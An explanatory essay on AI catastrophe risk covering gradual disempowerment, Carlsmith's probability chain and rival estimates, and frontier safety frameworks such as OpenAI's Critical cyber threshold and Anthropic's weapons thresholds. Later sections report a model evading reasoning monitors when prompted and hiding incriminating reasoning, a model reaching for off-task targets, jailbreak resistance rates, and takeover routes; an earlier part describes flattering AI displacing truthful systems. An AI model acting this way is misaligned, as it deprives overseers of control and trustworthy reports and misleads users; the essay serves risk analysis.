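In *Position* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that even incremental improvements in AI could undermine human influence over the economy, culture and states, which they call *gradual disempowerment*. People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions cannot function without them. A government that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content. If AI can do the work instead, the government has less reason to do so.

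In an invented country, the government raises $100 billion a year, $70 billion from workers and $30 billion from company profits. Companies replace most of their staff with AI because it is cheaper, and the government does the same in its tax offices and police stations. The economy grows and revenue doubles to $200 billion, but only $20 billion now comes from workers. A strike that halved workers' tax payments would have cost the government 35% of its revenue before the change, but would now cost it 5%. Companies provide the other 90% of revenue, so ministers have much more reason to worry about upsetting them.

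Government spending changes next. Schools used to pay for themselves partly through the taxes of the people they educated. Once those people no longer earn much, schools are simply an expense, and a government whose rivals are spending heavily on data centres will be tempted to cut school funding, even if no minister wishes children harm.

Citizens can still vote, but voting no longer gives them much control, and those who object have fewer ways to make the government listen. The government no longer depends on clerks and police officers who might refuse orders, and it can use AI to influence what people read and believe, which makes it harder for citizens to organise. Citizens may also become less able to judge what the government is doing. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions get worse at exercising human judgment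 each time they bypass it as too expensive, until people lack the expertise and standing to challenge AI systems' decisions.

Each step in this example may look sensible to the people who take it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority and no explicit goals, so it can lose control as many local and often rational decisions to delegate accumulate. Kulveit and colleagues think the resulting loss of influence would be global and permanent. They add that it could plausibly lead to human extinction, because people need substantial resources to flourish. For instance, AI-run industries might take over land and energy that people need to grow food.

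### Slow damage and sudden collapse

The state in this example might run smoothly for centuries without people having any real say in it. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) is more concerned with the accumulative hypothesis, that many smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken society until some further event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, that AI causes an existential catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources.

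Under the decisive hypothesis, catastrophe starts with one superintelligent system that can reach almost everything and whose power grows without any effective check. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many different AI systems each disrupt some part of society, and these disruptions make one another worse. Job losses might reduce trust in government, for example, which would make it harder to respond to a financial crisis.

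Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and fabricated videos and documents have made it hard to know what is true. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too busy with domestic problems to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

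This scenario includes hostile use in the form of crime, bioterrorism and the cyberattack. But the cyberattack is catastrophic only because earlier damage has left society unable to cope with it. An accident such as a faulty software update might have the same effect on an equally fragile society, so the hypothesis does not require an attacker.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity losing its future. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a crisis in one region can become global. This is good evidence that damage can spread, but it does not show that the damage would be permanent, since trade and travel recovered from the pandemic.

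### Assumptions dropped and added

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to have a hostile aim or any attack to succeed, but it still has to meet several demanding assumptions:

| Question | Catastrophe through an attack | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Where must AI perform well? | Against people who resist | In ordinary work |
| How widely must people adopt it? | One system or user may be enough | Across most important institutions |
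| Must anyone aim at harm? | Yes, or at something that requires acting against people | No |
| What has to fail? | Defences against the attack | Attempts to notice and correct the loss of influence |
| What makes it existential? | Extinction, or a loss that nobody can reverse | A loss of influence that nobody can reverse |

This route does not depend on harmful aims, so evidence that AI systems are honest and obedient, or that they are willing to deceive people, has little bearing on whether it could happen.

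Figures on how many companies use AI can show how far delegation has gone, but they do not measure loss of control. A hospital might have AI examine every scan while still training doctors who could take over tomorrow. A town that uses AI only to run its water supply has delegated less, but it has lost more control if nobody there still understands the pumps. Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may still have the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

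The same caution applies to individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, does not treat deferring to a model as harmful in itself. Deference can become disempowering if it distorts people's view of reality or leads them to value judgments that are not really their own. Even then, the harm to one user is very different from the permanent loss of influence over society that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

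### Can ownership keep people in charge?

People who no longer earn wages can still own things. Grace's point that AI systems accumulate nothing if their owners keep the earnings also applies here. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes on the argument, adds that if the systems earn their own money, governments can tax it heavily and give the proceeds to people.

As a rough calculation, suppose that AI-run organisations can own property and start with 1% of the world's capital, and that all capital earns 10% a year. The organisations reinvest everything, while people spend three percentage points of their return and reinvest the other seven. People's share would then fall from 99% to half in about 166 years. If the government taxed the organisations' returns at 30%, their capital would also grow by 7% a year, and people's share would stay at 99%.

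But the tax works only if the government still acts in people's interests, which is the assumption in doubt. Property rights also depend on courts and police to enforce them. Someone who loses their savings today can usually still work, but people who live entirely on investments or state payments would have no other source of income if they lost these.

Ownership would also protect some people much more than others. The critic expects economic power to become concentrated in a small group of owners, executives and officials. He or she guesses that total human disempowerment despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. For most citizens, losing their influence to a small elite may be little better than everyone losing it. The difference matters for prevention, though, because an elite still in charge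 could change course.

Defenders of the argument doubt that the elite would stay in charge, because formal power can outlast real power. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king does not decide how to spend the money. The owners of an AI-run company could similarly keep their titles while having little say in what it does. However, English kings did not give up their power quietly. Charles I fought a civil war and was executed, and James II was deposed. If today's leaders resisted as strongly, disempowerment would be turbulent and easy to notice.

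### Would governments still answer to voters?

Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work but receive a large share of public spending, partly because they vote. This is evidence that elections can protect people whose labour the state does not need. But pensioners live among workers whom the state does need, and who expect to grow old too. Nobody has yet seen how a democracy treats its citizens when it needs almost none of them to work.

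Oil-rich countries offer a partial comparison, since their governments can raise money without taxing many workers. Some are dictatorships, but Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a source of income that does not depend on citizens' labour. Norway is not a full test, however, because it still needs teachers, nurses and soldiers.

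### AI systems that warn people

Another reason for optimism is that AI could help people see what is happening. The critic argues that if developers solve alignment, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies will have truthful, superhuman advisers to warn them when they are about to lose power. Ordinary citizens could have AI systems that represent their political interests. Such a system might read a thousand-page bill overnight and explain which clause would weaken its user's right to appeal official decisions.

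A finance ministry's AI could follow its instructions perfectly and still recommend closing schools, because its job is to help the ministry rather than the pupils. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough. The critic thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misalignment or leave some people in power. The disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. Systems that do what their developer or owner wants could still disempower everyone else, while systems that protect the interests of humanity as a whole presumably would not.

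People might also prefer not to hear the warnings. In the notes, the critic develops a stronger version of the argument and finds it more convincing than expected. This version does not require any of the AI systems to seek power. About 20 leading AI companies compete for customers, who increasingly choose systems that flatter them and play down the long-term dangers. People who insist on truthful systems use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so they control a shrinking share of the economy.

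Even leaders who listen to the warnings might carry on because they expect their rivals to. The critic thinks so few leaders would need to cooperate that they could probably reach an agreement, especially with AI to help them negotiate and check that everyone complies.

### Would losing influence be bad?

Handing decisions to AI is not always a loss. The critic points out that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI could make better decisions for them. In a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett suggests that a peaceful decline in human power could even be good from an impartial point of view. He notes that the aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution, and that people do not generally regret it.

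The comparison with the aristocracy shows that a group can lose relative power without disaster. But aristocrats kept the protection of the law, and they lived in a society that still needed people to run it. A gradual loss of power to AI might be just as harmless if people kept similar protections, but Kulveit and colleagues expect those protections to weaken.

### Resistance and reversal

People who are losing their jobs or their say in government may resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues for describing societies that put up very little opposition. In both accounts, he says, each change reinforces the danger, whereas real changes also provoke reactions that slow or reverse them. English textile workers known as Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later destroyed threshing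 machines. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules on the use of AI.

Jedlička also expects countries to differ. The European Union might protect its workers better than the United States, and China controls its companies more tightly than either, so the same technology may have different results in different places. If one country handled the change badly, others might learn from it. He thinks even the expectation of very advanced AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to change how people develop it.

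These are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but they do not show that resistance would succeed. The Luddites' direct impact was short-lived. The screenwriters had power because studios needed scripts, and a strike would achieve much less if AI could write scripts that audiences liked just as well. Resistance is therefore likely to be most effective early, before many people have lost their jobs and before the danger is obvious. Jedlička acknowledges that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades.

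Delegation also becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts. A tax office that switched to AI last month can call its staff back, but after 20 years most of them will have retired, and nobody will have trained replacements. The office could still recover if it kept good records and a few people who knew how to do the work. The loss would be permanent only if nobody could rebuild those skills, even over several generations.

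The critic sees the slow pace as a reason to wait, since people will understand the problem better as it develops and will have better AI to help them solve it. But *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* uses "gradual" only in contrast to a sudden takeover, and says the process might take just a few years. If it took six years, a country that votes every four years would have one or two elections in which to change course, and by the first, voters might have noticed little except cheaper services.

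## Combining the assumptions into a probability

Even if every assumption in the argument for catastrophe seems plausible, the whole argument may still be unlikely to hold. One way to judge this is to give each assumption a probability and multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith did this in his report on power-seeking AI, and he published a number for every assumption, so other people can substitute their own. His numbers can also be used to calculate how much the estimated risk would rise if superhuman ability were proven.

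### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that gain power over people in ways nobody intended. All six premises refer to the period up to 2070. The probabilities express how confident he was and are not based on records of past events.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans, and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
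| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
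| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true. For example, the 40% for premise 5 is the chance that AI disempowers humanity, given that power-seeking systems have already done as much damage as about six hurricanes like Katrina.

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5%. He regards it as a lower bound even for this kind of catastrophe, because some routes to it do not need every premise. For instance, researchers might build such systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add one or two percentage points for such routes. The figure also excludes existential catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI.

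### What proof of superhuman ability would add

Suppose a developer proved tomorrow that it had built the systems in premise 1. If we replace 65% with 100% and leave everything else alone, the total becomes

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.079

or 7.9%. Certainty about capability therefore adds less than three percentage points. Proving a premise divides the total by the probability that the premise had before, so proof adds least when people already expected it. For someone who puts premise 1 at 95% today, the total would only rise from 7.5% to 7.9%. Proof of premise 3 or premise 5 would matter more, since either would raise the original 5.1% to 12.8%.

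Even this calculation gives superhuman test results too much weight, because premise 1 requires more than high performance. A program that designed better drugs than any chemist but made no plans of its own would not satisfy the premise.

In a later essay, Carlsmith gives an example, suggested by Grace, that works the same way. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, you think there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will say so. When you pass that point and see no sign, you learn that there is a waterfall but nothing about how big it is, so your chance of dying rises to 10%.

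### Why Carlsmith raised his estimate

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. The reason he gives in the later essay concerns the risk once advanced systems exist. His earlier total of 5%, with 65% on premise 1, implied that he would then be about 92% confident of avoiding an existential catastrophe. He expected to be much more worried than that when he imagined actually facing machines that surpass people in science, strategy and persuasion. If premise 1 stays at 65%, a total above 10% implies a risk above 15% once the systems exist.

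One objection is that fear is not evidence. Someone with a phobia of flying will feel surer of a crash once on board, but that is no reason to raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith accepts that whether to defer to a future reaction is a judgment call, and he trusts his future self more because he will have seen more by then. His argument is a good test of whether someone's probabilities are consistent, but it doesn't show which of the later premises was given too low a probability.

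The same test applies to anyone who expects to be alarmed by a future model. When GPT-4 was new, Carlsmith imagined someone who was 80% sure that GPT-6 would be "scary smart". This person would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50% if GPT-6 was scary smart and 10% if it was not. Their estimate should already be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If they say 10% now and jump to 50% when the model arrives, their first estimate ignored something they already expected.

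### When the other premises should move too

The probabilities of the later premises already assume that premise 1 is true, so learning only that it is true gives no reason to raise them, even if more capable AI seems to make those premises more likely. The probabilities should change only if the evidence shows something beyond the truth of premise 1.

A system far more capable than premise 1 requires, for example, may be harder for people to detect and correct. If this raised the probability of premise 5 from 40% to 60%, the total probability would be 11.9% instead of 7.9%, taking premise 1 as certain. Carlsmith chose 40% for premise 3 partly because 50 years is a long time to improve alignment, so systems that arrive decades early leave less time for that work. He also expects that if systems improve rapidly, people will have less experience with minor failures before they face major ones.

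Greater ability could also reduce the risk, for instance by helping researchers make AI systems safer. If that lowered the probability of premise 3 from 40% to 26%, it would cancel the effect of proving premise 1 and return the total to 5.1%. A capability result can therefore matter a great deal through its effects on other premises, but each effect needs its own argument.

### The same premises with other people's numbers

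The forecaster Eli Lifland gives his own probabilities for these premises in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* A group of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, also gave theirs. The company Good Judgment recruited them, and Carlsmith reports their median answers from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* His employer, Open Philanthropy, funded the project.

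| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 80% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 40% |
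| Product | 5.1% | 30% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about capability explains very little of the spread in these estimates. Lifland and Carlsmith give the same probability to premise 1, that people will be able to build such systems, but Lifland's total is about six times as high. The superforecasters give premise 1 a higher probability than either of them, yet their total is by far the lowest. A new benchmark record would therefore barely narrow the spread.

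Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ most over premise 5. If they adopted his 40%, the product of their probabilities would rise eightfold, to 1.7%. Carlsmith has moved only somewhat towards their view, because their written arguments did not persuade him and he is unsure how far to trust forecasters on questions this distant, where their record is less proven.

### Do long chains force the total down?

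The AI researcher Nate Soares considers 5% "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Critics distrust such estimates partly because of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to say that they are 98% sure of anything about the future, so they give each step a lower probability, and the product of all the steps comes out very low. Someone who never goes above 80% for any step cannot get above 26% with six steps or 11% with ten, however good the evidence is.

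The result also depends on which outcome is broken into steps. Suppose survival, rather than catastrophe, requires six things to go right, and we cautiously give each an 80% chance. The chance of survival is then 26% and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. Giving the same 80% to each of six steps toward catastrophe would reverse these figures.

Lifland prefers to start from survival for this reason. He compares the problem to a board game in which players aim for a position that makes winning very likely. For AI, such a position would have to stop every developer from deploying a system that disempowers humanity. If 20 developers each have an independent 95% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all of them avoid it is 36%. Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a near-ideal future would bring in too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse safe systems. Lifland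 answered that we still need to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent catastrophe, even if they aren't ideal.

Multiplying the probabilities in a long chain can also give too low an estimate because the steps are related. For example, an attacker who fools one piece of monitoring software may get past every check that uses it. In theory, conditional probabilities account for this, but people may not fully imagine a world in which the earlier steps have already happened. If AI systems have caused a trillion dollars of damage, then testing failed and earlier warnings did not lead to adequate action. Someone who pictures today's governments responding to that damage will probably give premise 5 too low a probability.

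Carlsmith acknowledges these dangers but points out that using fewer steps, or guessing the overall probability directly, can hide how many things must happen. For example, if a story has an AI system escape, earn money, buy a laboratory and release a disease, each detail makes the story easier to picture but also adds something that could fail to happen. Some outcomes do depend on many conditions, and showing that one method can be biased does not show that another is better.

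As a check, Carlsmith shortened his argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%. He also rewrote it to estimate the probability of avoiding catastrophe and got about 95%. These results are less reassuring than someone else's would be, because he already knew his first answer and deliberately kept his numbers consistent.

When the superforecasters estimated the total directly, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the six premises. The fallacy could explain this gap, but so could the use of medians. Suppose three people judge two premises. One gives 100% and 20%, another gives 20% and 100%, and the third gives 20% to both. Their own totals are 20%, 20% and 4%, so the median total is 20%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those gives only 4%, which is also a fivefold gap even though nobody made a mistake.

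An individual forecaster can avoid this problem by estimating the total both step by step and directly. Good Judgment's survey asked its forecasters which of the two results was higher. If the results differ widely, the forecaster has to find out whether the probability for some step is too low or the direct estimate left out a step.

### Several routes to the same result

A chain describes only one way for something to happen. Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, argues that several routes could each be enough by themselves, so blocking one does not make us safe. He lists four ways that AI might gain a decisive advantage over humanity:

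- Cheap computing power is already plentiful when someone discovers how to use it for general intelligence, so thousands or millions of AI systems can suddenly run.
- AI systems design faster hardware, run on it, and design the next generation sooner.
- AI systems design ever more intelligent systems, as in Good's intelligence explosion.
- People gradually hand over more of society's work to AI.

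If *n* routes are independent and have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, the chance that at least one of them happens is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The product in this formula is the chance that none of the routes occurs. For example, if each of four routes has a 20% chance, then *P* = 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Completely blocking one route would reduce this only to 49%. To get the probability of a catastrophe, we would still have to multiply *P* by the chance that AI systems with such an advantage used it disastrously.

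These routes are unlikely to be independent, because they share causes. Suppose all four are possible only if competition makes developers careless, which has a 50% chance. If it does, each route independently has a 40% chance, so each still has a 20% chance overall. But the chance that at least one happens is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or about 44%, compared with 59% if the routes were fully independent. It is lower because the routes tend to happen together, leaving more cases in which none happens. If all four always happened together, the chance would be 20%.

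If the individual probabilities stay the same, a shared cause that makes events tend to happen together therefore makes a chain of steps more likely to be completed, but makes it less likely that at least one of several routes succeeds. A shared cause is also a better target for prevention. In this example, ending the careless competition would close all four routes.

One route can also lead to another. Sotala notes that plentiful hardware could help start the cycle of faster hardware, which could in turn speed up the cycle of more intelligent systems. An estimate of the last route's probability is too low if it leaves out how the others might contribute to it. But listing more routes does not make any of them plausible. Sotala (2019) concludes in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* that each scenario needs its own assessment of how plausible it is and which safeguards would suit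 it.

### What the numbers can settle

The arithmetic can reveal conflicts in someone's beliefs, as it did for Carlsmith, and show which premises two people disagree about, but it can't make the original guesses more accurate. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also warns that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

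Some of the uncertainty comes from the wording of the questions. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that systems meeting Carlsmith's premise 1 would be possible by 2070, but only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by then. The definitions differ, so the answers don't contradict each other, though Carlsmith wonders whether the difference justifies such a large gap. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. This is much higher than their answer about 2070, partly because it covers another 130 years.

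Premise 6 is partly a question of values, which a good forecasting record does not help answer. If the superforecasters kept the same expectations about what will happen but used Carlsmith's 95% for this premise instead of their own 40%, the product of their probabilities would more than double, to 0.5%.

More research could narrow the range, but the evidence Hadshar reviewed in 2023 did not justify great confidence either that the risk was large or that there was none. The incidents of July 2026 added evidence about how AI agents behave, but very little about whether people could correct such behaviour on a larger scale. Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million. Carlsmith reports that Thorstad now thinks even that is too high and doubts that it makes sense to estimate the risk at all with what we know.

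People who disagree about the total can still agree about what would reduce it. Suppose better testing reduced the probability of premise 4 by 23% of its current value and left the others unchanged. Everyone's total would fall by the same proportion, Carlsmith's from 5.1% to 4.0% and Lifland's from 30% to 23%. The testing would remove about one percentage point of risk on Carlsmith's numbers and seven on Lifland's, so the two could still disagree about how much to spend on it.

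## Safety rules that treat capability as a sign of danger

AI companies must decide whether to release a model before forecasters agree on the probability of a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety policies in 2025. These policies usually include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises to add safeguards. A model can cross a threshold even if nobody plans to misuse it.

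These rules rely on capability mainly because a company can measure it before release, for example by having its model attack a web browser a hundred times and counting the successes. The company can't tell how many people would like to use the model to shut down a power grid, and it doesn't know how quickly hospitals will install the patches they receive.

Testing ability first makes sense because a catastrophe that requires a skill can't happen without it. If a company can show that its model is useless at biology, it does not need to know how many would-be bioterrorists there are. Finding that the model is good at biology is much less conclusive, because a catastrophe still depends on the other assumptions. Capability thresholds do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, which requires only that AI systems be good at ordinary jobs.

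### From a threat scenario to a decision

Suppose a developer worries that someone with a science degree will use its model to make a known biological weapon. It would deal with this threat in roughly five steps:

1. Threat scenario: the developer describes who might cause the harm and which parts of the work they could not do alone.
2. Capability threshold: it decides how much help would make the scenario a serious concern.
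3. Test: it measures how much help the model gives, usually with the safeguards switched off.
4. Safeguards: if the model reaches the threshold, or might, the developer adds protections such as filters, and tests those too.
5. Decision: it releases the model, limits who can use it, or waits.

Moving from the second step to the third is often difficult because developers describe thresholds in words, while many tests produce numbers. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's policy, describes the company's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. No exam score corresponds exactly to "significantly". Anthropic has a clearer marker for AI research. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Opus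 5.5 scored 55.8% on an internal test of real engineering problems, and that a model able to replace the company's research staff would probably score 85%.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends pairing each measure of danger with a measure of protection. In an invented example, a company might promise that if a model solves 80% of a set of laboratory problems, its filters must block 99% of dangerous requests, and that it will pause if they can't. The company should also be able to explain why 99% is enough and 90% is not, which requires returning to the threat scenario and estimating what would happen after the remaining 1% got through.

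### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines a High model as one that can write working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. Without human help, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened (specially protected) critical systems, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

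OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out Critical ability in its unreleased model Astra. It put the model under stricter security and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical, and it released the model two days later.

In one test, OpenAI tried Astra on 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It chose recently disclosed flaws because Astra might have seen older ones in training. Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary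 user's access into full control.

The targets were real software, so these results are good evidence of skill. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's detailed examples cover browsers and an operating system. Classifying Astra as Critical therefore took some judgment about how widely its skill applies.

The threshold partly tests the assumption that defences fail, since the targets must be well protected, but it does not require the model to beat defenders who notice an intrusion and respond. It also rests on the assumptions that someone would use the exploits to cause harm, that control of the software would bring power on a large scale, and that the damage would be severe.

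OpenAI's safeguards are mainly meant to make the assumption about harmful direction false, whether the harm would come from a user or from the model itself. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of these requests and Sol refused 59%. If someone made ten independent attempts at these rates, the chance that at least one would get past the model's refusals would be 59% for Astra and 99.5% for Sol. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI also needs its separate filters and stricter limits for suspicious accounts.

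OpenAI therefore limits who can use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. A small group of testers got them first, and OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Limiting access reduces the number of possible attackers. It also gives defenders time to fix flaws, which makes the assumption that defences fail less likely to hold.

Limiting customer access does not prevent damage by a misaligned model during training, before it has any customers. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring, and it delayed a larger training run until 28 August. It also built a test with tempting targets outside the assigned task. Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests and Astra in none, although Astra's results in AISI's supply-chain simulation were less favourable.

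Automated monitors also read Astra's written reasoning and can stop it from acting. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra has more control over its reasoning than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI is right that this does not show that Astra would try to evade them unprompted. Still, the rule relies more on safeguards as models improve, so a safeguard that becomes less reliable at the same time is a poor fit.

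### Claude Opus 5.5 and two weapons thresholds

Anthropic's second threshold, CB-2, concerns new chemical and biological weapons rather than known ones. The company treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), dated 22 September.

Anthropic puts Opus 5.5 in the CB-1 category as a precaution. It says the model is about as capable as earlier models that it had "conservatively" put there. When discussing one of them, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold. Anyone who cites the classification as proof that Opus 5.5 can help a beginner build a weapon is therefore claiming more than Anthropic does.

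For CB-2, Anthropic did conclude that Opus 5.5's weaknesses prevent it from replacing scarce human experts. Experts who tested the model found that it struggled to produce genuinely new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on the abstracts of papers. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice.

Outsiders can't easily check that judgment. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, which examines the public evidence for the same decision about Mythos 5.1, highlights how much the decision depends on evaluations that people have to run. The threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks company policies, reports that the earlier wording was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. The revised wording is about whether a model could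 replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could plausibly meet the first description and not the second.

CB-1 assumes that performance in tests carries over to the laboratory, which the biology trial with mid-2025 models gives some reason to doubt. It also assumes that somebody wants such a weapon, can get the materials and can release it before anyone intervenes. CB-1's definition includes the possibility of catastrophic damage, so no test of the model can establish that possibility.

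Fable 5's safeguards are meant to keep its help from people who would misuse it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that classifiers screen requests, and when one detects a biology request it is meant to guard against, a less capable model answers instead. The safeguards don't make a disease easier to treat or contain, so they would not limit the damage if an attacker got the same help from another company's model.

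Anthropic does not choose safeguards by threshold alone. Claude Sonnet 5.5, also from September, and Claude Haiku 5.5, from October, have the same classification as Opus 5.5. But Anthropic judged them well below Opus 5.5 in the abilities relevant to new weapons and gave them narrower safeguards. Only Opus 5.5 has the expanded safeguards, which also restrict biology research that can be used for both good and harm. This is sensible because a model just below a threshold may be much more dangerous than one far below it.

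### Rules based on estimated risk

If these rules are meant to limit risk, companies could set a limit on risk itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, consider this approach more principled than capability thresholds. For example, a company might promise that its model will not raise the yearly probability of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a stated number of percentage points.

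A risk threshold has the advantage of taking account of everything between ability and harm. Suppose a rule allows a model to add at most 0.1 successful attacks a year. Attackers make 100 attempts a year, and the model's help raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 1% to 3%. If attackers can use the model in every attempt, it adds two successful attacks a year. If safeguards block its help in 95% of attempts, it adds 0.1, which the rule allows. A capability threshold classifies the model the same way in both cases.

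But nobody knows the number of attempts. If it is somewhere between 10 and 1,000, the model with safeguards adds between 0.01 and 1 attacks a year, so it could pass or fail by a factor of ten. A company eager to release the model could choose a low number, and critics would struggle to prove the company wrong, whereas a working exploit is much harder to dispute.

Koessler and her co-authors accept that risk is harder to measure reliably than capability. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. This seems right for now. A company that makes even a rough estimate of risk has to explain why it chose a particular capability threshold, and it can test whether a model has reached that threshold without first determining how many terrorists there are.

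Comparisons between models also suggest that safety rules should not consider ability alone. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial language models on chemical and biological topics, measuring what each model knew, how well it resisted repeated attempts to get round its rules, and how usable its harmful answers were. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and when the models that resisted well did give way, their answers were no less usable. Ranking the models by knowledge alone would miss differences in both resistance and usability.

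Anthropic has moved some way towards judging overall risk. *Section 2*, an online summary of its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, says that a new version of its policy in February 2026 put less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that people would probably stop much of the harm if it occurred. Anthropic also raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", because the incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. A rule based only on ability would not have taken those incidents into account. However, because the estimate is a word rather than a number, outsiders can't tell how much more risk Anthropic would accept.

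### How well the policies explain the steps to harm

Stelling and colleagues assessed the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Developers could improve a great deal using existing practices, since a company that matched the best one on every criterion would score 54%.

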